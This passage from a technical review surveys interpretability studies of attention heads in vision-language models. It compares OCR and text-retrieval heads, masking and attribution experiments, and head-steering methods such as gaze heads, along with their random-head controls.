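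They compared the OCR heads with text retrieval heads by Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. The similarity was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B, which they describe as low. But Jaccard similarity gives smaller numbers than the overlap that Li and colleagues report. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of $J$ share $2J/(1+J)$ of their heads, so 0.347 corresponds to 52% and 0.133 to 23%. The 52% is almost the same as the 51% that Li and colleagues call partly shared. OCR heads also outnumber text retrieval heads, which lowers the Jaccard similarity further even if most of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

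The masking results are better evidence of a difference. The table gives Qwen2-VL-7B's F1 scores (word overlap with the correct answer) with 20 heads masked.

| Benchmark | Evidence | No mask | OCR heads | Text retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Image | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Multi-Page DocVQA | Images | 69.1 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| Natural Questions | Text | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
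| HotpotQA | Text | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |

The OCR heads matter for documents but hardly at all for text. The text retrieval heads matter most for text, but masking them also lowers the DocVQA score by 9.2 points, so some of them appear to be used for both text and documents. The separation on documents is clearer in InternVL2-8B, where masking the OCR heads lowered the DocVQA score from 39.1 to 24.2, while masking the text retrieval heads did no more harm than masking random ones.

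Huangfu and colleagues had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and scored heads at every token the models got right. They found text retrieval heads separately, with text-only prompts. In Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 336 heads, the top 20 for OCR and the top 20 for text retrieval shared 13 heads for passages, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, compared with about one expected by chance.

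In the crossed test, deleting either set of heads impaired the other task. Deleting the top 20 text retrieval heads raised the OCR error rate on passages (the edit distance from the correct text, scaled from 0 to 1) from 0.11 to 0.62. Deleting the top 20 OCR heads lowered text retrieval recall from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, depending on which kind of OCR was used to rank them.

General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this. Deleting the heads common to both sets lowered scores on POPE, the object-presence benchmark, by at most 0.56 percentage points, not significantly more than deleting random heads from the same layers did. The shared heads therefore seem to matter for copying text but not for recognising objects.

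The result is less consistent in Qwen3-VL-2B. Deleting the top 20 OCR heads left text retrieval unchanged. Deleting the top 27 lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.41 when the heads were ranked on tables and to 0.34 when they were ranked on formulas, but only to 0.97 when they were ranked on ordinary passages.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Twenty heads are 6% of Qwen2-VL-2B but a smaller share of the 7B model that Baek and colleagues tested, which has more heads that could compensate. For the text test, Huangfu and colleagues required the model to reproduce a hidden sentence, while Baek and colleagues used questions that a model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training. Together, the two studies support a common group of heads that copy both typed and pictured text, along with other heads that mainly read images. The size of the common group depends on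 the model.

### Heads sorted by function

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied the question using CogVision, a dataset that splits 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 steps and labels each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling a fact or doing arithmetic. For every head and function, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the head's output whether the model was performing that function. They assigned a head to a function if its classifier for that function was among the most accurate 10%.

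In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of these heads belonged to more than one function. This is a weaker kind of sharing than using the same heads for text and image evidence, because the functions are different tasks. A head that belongs to both object recognition and colour recognition would count as shared, though both tasks are visual.

A further weakness of the classifier is that its input includes the average output of all heads in the layer as well as the head's own, so a head can score well because its layer is informative. Still, masking shows that the selected heads matter in some models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on basic visual steps was 12.9% with the selected heads masked and 71.0% with random ones masked. But masking the heads for object recognition left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score unchanged at 55% on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge.

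Jiang and colleagues also report heads that attend to both image and text tokens, and describe them as "likely mediating" between vision and language. Attention to both is consistent with mediation, but a head that only adds two unrelated contributions could also attend to both.

### The same task in two formats

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of text and images. It uses five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model counts how often "banana" occurs in a list of words or how many bananas are in a picture. The other tasks cover arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

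For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to do the task. A component is an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron at a particular position in the prompt. They estimated how much each component affects the answer, using gradients to approximate activation patching, and kept those with the largest effects. They then replaced every other component's value with its value from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit is the smallest set that preserves more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

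To compare two circuits, they divided the intersection by the union and corrected for chance:

$$\text{NIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\text{IoU}_{\text{random}}$ comes from random circuits of the same sizes. Averaged over Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the text and image circuits overlapped by only 18%. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that hold the picture or the list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token of the prompt. Heads that fetch evidence for the answer work at the question and the last token, so those two figures are the relevant ones here. They average heads and neurons together, and can't be compared directly with the 51% for retrieval heads.

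Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits between the text and image versions of a task. When they swapped the components at the question's positions, the circuits worked almost as well as before. Swapping the components at the last token also did little harm, but swapping those that process the picture or the list was as bad as using random components.

They conclude that different components do equivalent work on the question and the answer. If so, low overlap in location doesn't imply different computation. But the few components common to both circuits may account for most of the performance, in which case a swap would change little because it leaves them in place. Swapping only the components that differ would distinguish the two explanations.

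Images may need different heads because their vectors start out unlike those of words. The researchers found that image tokens come to resemble the tokens of the matching text only gradually, and mostly after the question tokens have attended to them. Copying image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They report the best of many combinations of layers, so some of this gain may be luck.

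High overlap between the heads used for text and image evidence doesn't prove that the computation is the same. If the vector for an "8" printed in an image points in a different direction from the vector for a typed "8", the same $W_V$ and $W_O$ will turn them into different outputs.

Huangfu and colleagues tested what the common heads pass on from an image. They made pairs of images that differ in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". While Qwen2-VL-2B transcribed the first image, they kept each head's attention weights fixed and replaced only the values at the changed character with those from the second image. Doing this in the common heads moved the model's preference towards the second image's character by 4.5 logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) for passages, compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. Replacing values elsewhere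 in the image had no effect.

The heads therefore carry the character's identity as well as attending to its location. The model still wrote the original character, so other components contribute to the answer. Both characters in each pair came from images, so the experiment did not test whether typed and printed characters are interchangeable to these heads. One could test this by inserting the value of a typed "8" at the position of the printed "3" and checking whether the preference moves by a similar amount.

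## What breaks when the heads are removed

Removing a single attention head rarely changes what a vision-language model answers about an image, but removing a well-chosen set of twenty can make it fail to locate almost any object. Researchers disagree about whether visual information reaches the text through many heads or depends on a few. Their experiments differ in what they remove, how many heads they remove at once, and what they ask the model to do.

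### Blocking whole groups of layers

The coarsest experiments block every head in a range of layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with nine-layer windows in LLaVA-1.5-13B. When they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in roughly layers 0 to 4, the answer's probability dropped by 60%. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% on four of the six question types and was smaller on the other two, which ask the model to compare objects or combine conditions. These are relative changes, so a 60% drop takes a probability of 0.9 down to 0.36.

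To find out what information moves at each depth, the researchers split the image tokens into those showing the objects in the question and the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the second. They infer that the question tokens first take in general information about the whole image and later take in details of the relevant objects. The answer emerges in the middle layers, as the last prompt token takes in this information from the question tokens. When they converted the last token's residual stream into word probabilities at every layer, the correct word's probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model.

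The evidence for the first stage is weaker than for the second. Blocking all attention to the image forces the question tokens to attend only to text, which never happens in normal use, so some of the 60% may reflect disruption rather than missing information. The "other" tokens also usually outnumber those showing the objects, so blocking them is a larger intervention. The first stage also varies between models, with the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B taking less information from these other tokens.

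### Removing one head at a time

A nine-layer window covers more than a fifth of LLaVA-1.5-13B, so it can't identify individual heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tried removing heads one by one. They showed ten models photographs with one main object and asked for its name in a single word. For each model, they used 200 photographs whose main object it had named correctly.

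A head was blocked by replacing its keys and values for the image tokens with averages from 100 photographs. The head could still attend to the image and take information from text as usual, but the image tokens no longer gave it any information specific to the photograph in the prompt.

Blocking single heads had little effect. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit caused by blocking every head.

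Removing a single head may have little effect, either because each head makes a small, separate contribution or because several heads supply the same information and the others make up for the missing one. Researchers call this redundancy when the other heads were already supplying the information, and self-repair when later parts of the model change their output to compensate for the loss.

Suppose that heads A and B both carry the information that the photograph shows a dog. The answer's logit is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Blocking either head alone changes nothing, so testing one head at a time would give both a score of zero, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer.

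### Head attribution

To detect such heads, Kim and colleagues block many at once. For each photograph, they block a random 75% of the model's heads, record the answer's logit, and repeat this 10,000 times with new random selections. They then fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads were intact:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has one entry per head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The true value $\pi(x)$ is the answer's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that it is 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when every head is intact. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much head $n$ adds to the logit on average, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers call this method head attribution.

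In the example, head A gets a coefficient of about 0.75 because B is blocked in 75% of the runs, and in those runs A raises the logit from 0 to 1. In the other 25%, A makes no difference. If the researchers blocked only 12.5% of heads at a time, A's coefficient would fall to about 0.125, and A would appear almost unimportant. In their tests, blocking more than half of the heads at a time produced better rankings than blocking fewer.

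The linear model fits well. On held-out runs, it explained 77% to 92% of the variance in the logit, depending on the vision-language model. The smallest model in each of the four families had the best fit. However, the held-out runs, like those used for fitting, had 75% of heads blocked. The fit therefore shows that contributions roughly add up in a heavily damaged model, which may not be true of an intact one.

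The heads with large coefficients are mostly in the middle and later layers. Some matter for nearly every photograph, while others matter only for certain objects. Photographs of the same object tend to produce similar coefficients even when its size and position differ. Rewording the question also changed the coefficients little. Under nine other prompts, their average cosine similarity with the originals was 0.91 to 0.97.

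A head's coefficient had no significant correlation with how much the head attends to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attend heavily to the image but contribute little to the answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that image attention is an unreliable guide to a head's importance. They measured total attention to the image, averaged over all text tokens, and attention sinks can inflate that measure. Attention from the right token to the right part of the image could still be a better guide.

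### Redundant heads

Kim and colleagues use two measures to check whether a set of heads accounts for the model's behaviour. **Faithfulness** is $\pi(x)$ when only the chosen heads are intact, and should be close to 1. **Completeness** is $\pi(1-x)$ when only the chosen heads are blocked, and should be close to 0. In the example, A alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because B still supplies the answer when A is blocked. Only A and B together score well on both measures.

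The researchers added heads in order of their coefficients until faithfulness rose above 0.8, and separately until completeness fell below 0.2. Head attribution reached both thresholds with fewer heads than choosing heads at random, by image attention or by the effect of removing each head on its own. Reaching the completeness threshold took many more heads than reaching the faithfulness threshold, and the gap was wider in larger models.

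This gap is strong evidence that the heads' contributions overlap. If they simply added up, a set that produced 0.8 of the logit by itself would leave 0.2 when blocked, and both thresholds would require the same heads. The wider gap in larger models suggests more redundancy, as Kim and colleagues argue, but it doesn't distinguish redundancy from self-repair. That would require checking whether the remaining heads change their outputs when others are blocked.

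### Which tokens matter

Kim and colleagues also looked for the text tokens that receive the image information. They kept only the heads needed for a faithfulness of 0.8, then blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only tokens that mattered were in the label marking the start of the model's reply, including its final colon. Letting just three of these tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the logit. The equivalent figure for the other nine models was 82% to 99%.

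The question's tokens received almost no image information, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that image information reaches the last token through the question. The different questions may explain this. "What is the main object in the image?" is the same for every photograph and doesn't name anything in it. Zhang and colleagues used questions like "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the model can find the door and the bed in the image as it processes those words.

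The two methods also block different information, because Zhang and colleagues removed all attention to the image, while Kim and colleagues left an average image in place. If the question tokens pick up only general properties that most photographs share, the first method would remove this information and the second would largely preserve it. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw their largest drop when they blocked the lowest layers, while Kim and colleagues found few important heads there.

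To find which image tokens matter in the LLaVA models, Kim and colleagues repeated the regression, blocking 75% of the image tokens at a time. Only some of the main object's tokens contributed to the answer, along with a few in the background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's contribution correlated at 0.70 with the attention it received when the researchers gave important heads more weight. Attention is therefore a reasonable guide to which image tokens matter once the important heads are known.

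Most of the necessary information seems to come from the object's own tokens. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced these tokens with an average image embedding before they entered LLaVA-1.5-7B's language backbone. How often the model included the object when listing the image's contents fell from 58% to 19%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered this rate only to 57%.

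### Masking twenty heads

Park and colleagues tested a task with a more precise answer. The model receives a phrase describing an object and writes the coordinates of a box around it. The answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. They used 200 examples from RefCOCO to find the visual retrieval heads, which attend most to the correct region while the model writes its answer. They then masked the top-ranked heads by deleting their outputs.

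| Box accuracy on RefCOCO (%) | No mask | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Random 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 85.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

Masking the top head alone lowered accuracy by at most about one point, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that single heads rarely matter. Masking the top twenty lowered it by 56 to 85 points across these four models and seven others, while masking twenty random heads lowered it by at most 8 points.

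The masked models usually wrote a properly formatted box in the wrong place. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still rarely produced outputs that couldn't be read as a box. It could still follow the instructions and write coordinates, so the loss of accuracy doesn't look like a general breakdown.

Masking visual retrieval heads also did more damage than masking the same number of Kang and colleagues' localization heads, even though the localization heads' attention maps outline objects well.

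But the ranking of visual retrieval heads is only a rough guide to their importance. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the top five lowered accuracy to 79%, while masking the top five heads ranked by attention from the prompt lowered it to 56%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, accuracy was 33% with ten visual retrieval heads masked and 80% with ten heads chosen by attention from the prompt masked.

The random heads also weren't matched by layer to the visual retrieval heads. All twenty of the visual retrieval heads masked in Qwen2.5-VL-7B are in layers 14 to 19, and seven are in layer 19, a quarter of that layer's heads. Some of the difference may therefore come from general damage to those layers.

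### Beyond drawing boxes

Heads found through box prediction might only help the model write coordinates. To check this, Park and colleagues masked the same heads on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Benchmark (accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, %) | No mask | Top 20 | Random 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (object attributes) | 74.8 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Spatial457 (single objects) | 78.2 | 36.9 | 76.4 |
| SpatialRGPT (object sizes) | 50.8 | 22.9 | 46.2 |
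| CV-Bench (visual perception) | 87.6 | 68.7 | 87.1 |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | 63.0 | 47.7 | 63.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 88.4 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 66.5 | 43.0 | 69.4 |

Across the four models and seven benchmarks, masking the visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 9 to 41 points. Masking random heads changed accuracy by between −4.6 and +3.4 points. In one example, a model correctly described a bike as purple before masking but described it as "not clearly visible in the image" afterward.

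The heads therefore do more than help write coordinates, but most of these losses are much smaller than the losses on predicting boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 79 points on RefCOCO but only 10 on MMStar. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. Other questions may need only a rough impression of the image, which the remaining heads can supply.

### Other ways to choose the heads

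Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, also score heads by their attention to the relevant region, but measure that attention from the question's tokens. They call the top-scoring heads context-aware retrieval heads, or CoRe heads. Their datasets include long documents and video as well as photographs, so the relevant region can be a page, a figure or an object moving across several frames.

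In Qwen3-VL-4B, the head rankings from four datasets had pairwise correlations of 0.79 to 0.92. About 30 heads were in the top 5% (about 58 of 1,152) for all four datasets, or roughly half of each dataset's top heads. The other heads in the top 5% vary to some extent with the dataset.

The researchers masked 5 to 30 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-OneVision while the models answered questions about long documents. They report that masking the top CoRe heads lowered performance significantly, while masking the lowest-ranked heads had minimal effect. The lowest-ranked heads are a weak control, since they may be in layers that matter little for this task. The researchers also masked random heads, which is a more informative comparison.

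CoRe heads are more concentrated in some models than others. Qwen3-VL has few, in a limited range of layers (mostly layers 44 to 56 in Qwen3-VL-32B), while InternVL3.5 has high-scoring heads at nearly every depth. This fits Park and colleagues' masking results, in which InternVL3.5-8B kept 64% accuracy with ten heads masked, more than any of the other three models in their main comparison. Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models have more redundancy is compatible with the concentration in Qwen3-VL-32B, because a narrow range of layers can still contain many heads that supply the same information.

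Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found milder effects in *Process then Retrieve*. They ranked PaliGemma-3B's heads by average attention to image tokens, suppressed the top ones, and had Gemma-3-12B judge the output.

| Heads suppressed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions judged accurate (%) | 83 | 81 | 78 | 66 |
| Answers judged accurate (%) | 68 | 72 | 72 | 68 |

Captions became less accurate, but answers to questions were as accurate with twenty heads suppressed as with none. Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 images. With 100 images, an accuracy figure near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the four-point rise in question answering could easily be chance. The 17-point decline in captioning is probably real, but they don't report the effect of suppressing random heads, so some of the decline may be damage that suppressing any heads would cause.

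Twenty heads are 14% of the 144 in PaliGemma-3B but only 2.6% of those in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where masking them nearly eliminated correct boxes. A likely reason for the milder effect in PaliGemma-3B is that choosing heads by total image attention picked out the wrong ones, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' results. When Park and colleagues masked the visual retrieval heads in the 10B version of PaliGemma 2, box accuracy fell from 74% to 12%, so PaliGemma models aren't generally robust to losing twenty heads.

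### How the process can be both distributed and sparse

Kim and colleagues describe the flow of visual information as distributed, while Park and colleagues describe visual retrieval as sparse. Both groups tested InternVL2.5-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a few heads. A task that depends on about twenty heads out of 784 is distributed, because no single head is essential, but it is also sparse, because most heads aren't needed. Park and colleagues' results support both descriptions, since masking one head did almost nothing and masking twenty was disastrous.

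They also measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues measured the answer's logit, which can fall gradually, while Park and colleagues counted correct answers. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer relative to its closest rival, and the rest of the model favours the rival by 4. The right answer leads by 6. With five heads removed it still leads by 1, but with seven removed it trails by 1. Accuracy on this question stays perfect and then drops to zero, although every head contributes the same amount. Accuracy can therefore collapse between five and ten removed heads, as it did in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without redundancy or self-repair.

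The type of ablation matters too. Kim and colleagues remove only what a head takes from the specific photograph, while Park and colleagues delete its whole output, including anything it takes from text. If a head also carries part of the description "the dog on the left", deleting its output removes some of the instruction along with the visual evidence. This may cause some of the damage in Park and colleagues' experiments.

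The tasks probably also require different information. Schaumlöffel and colleagues randomly rearranged all the image tokens before they entered LLaVA-1.5-7B's language backbone. The model still included the right object in its list 62% of the time, slightly more often than before, but its success at drawing boxes fell from 35% to 2%. A model can name a dog from any of several tokens, in any order, but drawing a box around it depends on where those tokens belong in the image, so fewer heads may be able to substitute for one another in that task.

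Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that very few heads carried most of the causal effect in classification and localization, and that these heads largely differed between the two tasks. However, localization also depended on the heads that were critical for classification. They infer that the model identifies the object before locating it. If so, predicting a box can fail at either step, while naming the object requires only the first.

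Park and colleagues' masking is close to a completeness test because it measures what the model can do without the chosen heads. By this measure, a set of twenty heads is nearly complete for boxes in several models. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, needed many more heads for completeness than for faithfulness when the task was naming an object. Park and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so it isn't known whether those twenty heads could supply enough visual information on their own.

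An experiment could separate the explanations by blocking only the image information in InternVL2.5-8B's twenty visual retrieval heads, using Kim and colleagues' averages, and testing the model on both tasks. If the model could still name objects but not locate them, the difference would come mainly from the task. If it could still do both, the damage in Park and colleagues' experiment would have come largely from deleting everything else the heads carry.

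## Redirecting the heads, and the comparison with random heads

Masking heads tests whether a model needs them, while steering tests whether redirecting them changes what the model writes. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) redirected 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and made the model describe a chosen comic panel 83.1% of the time. A few months later, Kadir and Sonntag reported in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that random heads from the same layers steered the model about as well on a different task, but that masking distinguished some of their selected heads from random ones.

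### Heads that follow the description

Gandikota and Bau placed six comic panels side by side in one image and asked about each panel in turn, with questions such as "What is happening in the third panel from the left?" For every head, they measured how much attention the last prompt token paid to each panel. This gives a 6×6 table per head, in which $A_{kj}$ is the attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is the average of the table's diagonal:

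$$\text{Gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

The score uses the raw amount of attention. Dividing each row by its total would instead give the share of the head's image attention that falls on the correct panel. Gandikota and Bau rejected this because a head that puts only 1% of its attention on the image would get a perfect score if that 1% always fell on the correct panel.

But heads that ignore the question can also score well on the raw amount. If a head attends to the panels the same way for every question, its six diagonal entries add up to at most 1, so its gaze score can reach 1/6, or about 0.17. Most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less, so such a head could rank above most others. The highest-scoring heads exceed 0.5, which is only possible if their attention changes with the question.

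Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared the two versions of the score in three audio-language models asked to describe what one of six speakers in a recording said. The top 100 heads by raw attention and the top 100 by share had 69 heads in common in one model, 37 in another and 4 in the third. In the third model, the heads chosen by raw attention steered the description to the right speaker in 1.7% of trials, and those chosen by share did so in 99.0%. Raw attention worked better in the other two models, where the heads it chose steered the description to the right speaker much more often than a random set did.

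The 100 heads with the highest gaze scores in Qwen3-VL-8B make up 8.7% of its 1,152 heads and are concentrated in layers 20 to 28. They also follow the panels when the model describes a whole strip without being asked about a particular panel. Their attention stays on the first panel while the model describes it, moves to the second within a few tokens of the model starting to describe that one, and continues this way to the sixth. When the prompt asks for the panels in reverse order, the attention moves from right to left, so the heads aren't just scanning the image in a fixed direction. A set of 100 random heads shows no such pattern.

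Gandikota and Bau also found an effect in the same layers when they edited the residual stream in a separate experiment. They computed the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse, then added it back at one layer at a time. Adding it in layers 20 to 28 made the model count panels from the right. The method worked much less well for the other 719 possible orderings of six panels, so they looked for heads that could find any panel the question named.

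### Redirecting 100 heads

To steer a head, Gandikota and Bau add a constant $\beta$ to its attention scores for the target panel's tokens before the softmax, and subtract $\beta$ from its scores for the other panels. They leave the scores for text tokens unchanged. The new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,e^{b_j}}{\sum_m A_{im}\,e^{b_m}}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} +\beta & \text{target panel} \\ -\beta & \text{other panels} \\ 0 & \text{text} \end{cases}$$

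Their default $\beta$ is 10,000, which puts practically all of the head's attention on the target panel, including any that would otherwise have gone to text. In Das's audio experiments, about four fifths of the attention that a strong bias moved onto the target came from the prompt's text and the attention sink, and the rest came from the other speakers.

The test used 500 new strips, in which each panel showed a different action. The model answered "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" while the researchers steered the heads to each panel in turn. Claude Sonnet then judged which panel the answer described. Incoherent answers and answers almost identical to the unsteered one counted as misses.

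| Heads redirected in Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers describing the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high image attention for their layer | 69.0% |
| 100 localization heads | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Redirecting 5 gaze heads gave 36% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy peaked at 100 heads and fell to 73% with 200. Redirecting every head made most answers incoherent, probably because no head could then attend to the question or to the words already written.

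The localization heads, which Kang and colleagues select by how compact their attention maps are, share only 26 heads with the gaze heads. The localization heads still steer the model far more often than the random heads do, so a head doesn't need a top gaze score to be useful for steering. The gaze score has a clearer advantage with small sets of heads. With 10 heads, gaze heads reached 45%, localization heads 24% and the heads with high image attention 10%.

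Steering also works while the model is writing. Gandikota and Bau moved the target to a new panel every 50 tokens, in a random order. The order in which the model described the panels had a correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets, or 0.59 when scored by a second judge that didn't know the targets. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" even when the content came from panels 2, 4 and 3.

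The heads found with comics also work on photographs. The researchers steered them to the box around an object in a photograph from COCO, a large annotated collection, and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image". The model named the right kind of object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they steered random heads. For large objects, steering random heads produced the right answer 36.6% of the time, perhaps because the model would often have named a large object anyway. The test excluded most small objects because their boxes contained too few image tokens.

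### Models without comparable heads

Gandikota and Bau repeated the comic test on nine other models, using the number of heads that gave the best result for each.

| Model | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
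| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of gaze heads. They tentatively attribute this to the vision encoder, which these models keep frozen, whereas Ovis, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5 train it together with the language model. A frozen encoder may produce image tokens that don't distinguish the panels well enough. The difference between Bunny and Ovis gives this explanation some support, because both use the same type of encoder. But they also have different language backbones, and the LLaVA models received a horizontally squashed strip in which each panel was only about four tokens wide.

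Das's results make the list of exceptions less certain. With heads ranked by raw attention, Das steered Bunny to the target in 40.8% and 38.3% of trials on two layouts, compared with 22.5% and 4.2% for random heads. Qwen2-VL, which did well on the comics, reached only 17.5%, close to chance. So whether a model appears to have gaze heads may depend on the test as well as the model's training.

### Twelve ways to choose the heads

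Kadir and Sonntag examined how much the selected heads depend on the scoring method. They scored the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to one panel in a strip of six, and varied three choices:

- The question named a panel by its position ("the third panel from the left") or described its content ("Find the truck").
- They measured attention from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the answer tokens.
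- The strips consisted of comic panels or COCO photographs.

This gives twelve sets of 100 heads. One set comes from Gandikota and Bau's method, which combines positions, the last prompt token and comics. Combining descriptions with answer tokens corresponds to the method for finding visual retrieval heads, whose removal stopped models from drawing correct boxes.

| What changes | Heads in common out of 100 (median) | Range |
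|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of strips | | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attending position | 49 | 36–79 |

Changing the attending position replaces about half of the 100 heads, even though the model and images stay the same. The sets are still clearly related, since two random sets of 100 would share only about 9 heads. But a list of a model's "visual heads" means little without the question and attending position used to produce it.

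### Steerability and necessity

Kadir and Sonntag then tested each set in two ways. A set is **steerable** if forcing its heads to attend to a region moves the answer towards that region. It is **necessary** if the model does worse when the heads can't attend to the image.

Redirecting a set of heads can change the model's answer even when masking their attention to the image doesn't, and vice versa. If a head normally attends only to text, masking its attention to the image changes nothing, but forcing it to attend to a dog in the image might make it copy information about the dog into the residual stream. Conversely, the model may need a group of heads to recognise the dog, but redirecting them may not change the answer because hundreds of other heads still attend to the whole image.

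The steering test uses a 2×2 grid of photographs and a multiple-choice question whose options correspond to the four cells. Let $c$ be the target option and $d$ another option chosen at random. The steering contrast for a set of heads $S$ is

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

where $S \to c$ means steering the heads to the cell that shows $c$. The probabilities come from a single pass through the model, which reads the next-token probabilities of the letters A to D without generating any text.

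The necessity test uses one photograph and four options. The researchers stop the heads from attending to any image token and measure how far the probability of the correct option drops. They then repeat this with an unrelated photograph that matches none of the options, and subtract the second drop from the first:

$$\text{NCS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{drop}_{\text{matched}} - \text{drop}_{\text{mismatched}}\big]$$

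Suppose a grid shows a dog, a car, a boat and a chair, and "dog" is the target option. If the probability of "dog" is 0.70 when the heads attend to the dog and 0.20 when they attend to the car, the steering contrast is 0.50. If both probabilities are 0.70, the contrast is 0, because redirecting the heads from the car to the dog does not make "dog" more likely.

For the necessity contrast, the model receives a single photograph of the dog. Masking lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.99 to 0.79, a drop of 0.20. With an unrelated photograph of a bridge, masking lowers it from 0.22 to 0.19, a drop of 0.03. The contrast is the difference between the two drops, 0.17.

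Subtracting the mismatched drop doesn't remove the effect of general damage, as Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge. A model shown a bridge is already guessing among the four options and has little accuracy to lose. In their experiments the mismatched drop averaged close to zero, so the contrast was almost the same as the matched drop. Kadir and Sonntag needed other controls to rule out general damage.

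### Random heads as a control

The main control is a layer-matched random set, which has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but none of the same heads. Gandikota and Bau drew their random heads from layers 20 to 35, a wider range than the layers that contain most of the gaze heads.

The choice of control can change the result considerably. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew their random heads from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, the control's steering accuracy rose from 14.6% to 38.6%, still far below the 83.1% for gaze heads.

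Random sets may also differ widely in their effects. Das found that the steering accuracy of five layer-matched random sets spanned 64 percentage points in one audio model but only 2.5 in another. Kadir and Sonntag therefore ranked each selected set against 20 layer-matched random sets.

The table shows the results for the six sets found with photographs. The random sets' average necessity contrast was within 0.004 of zero.

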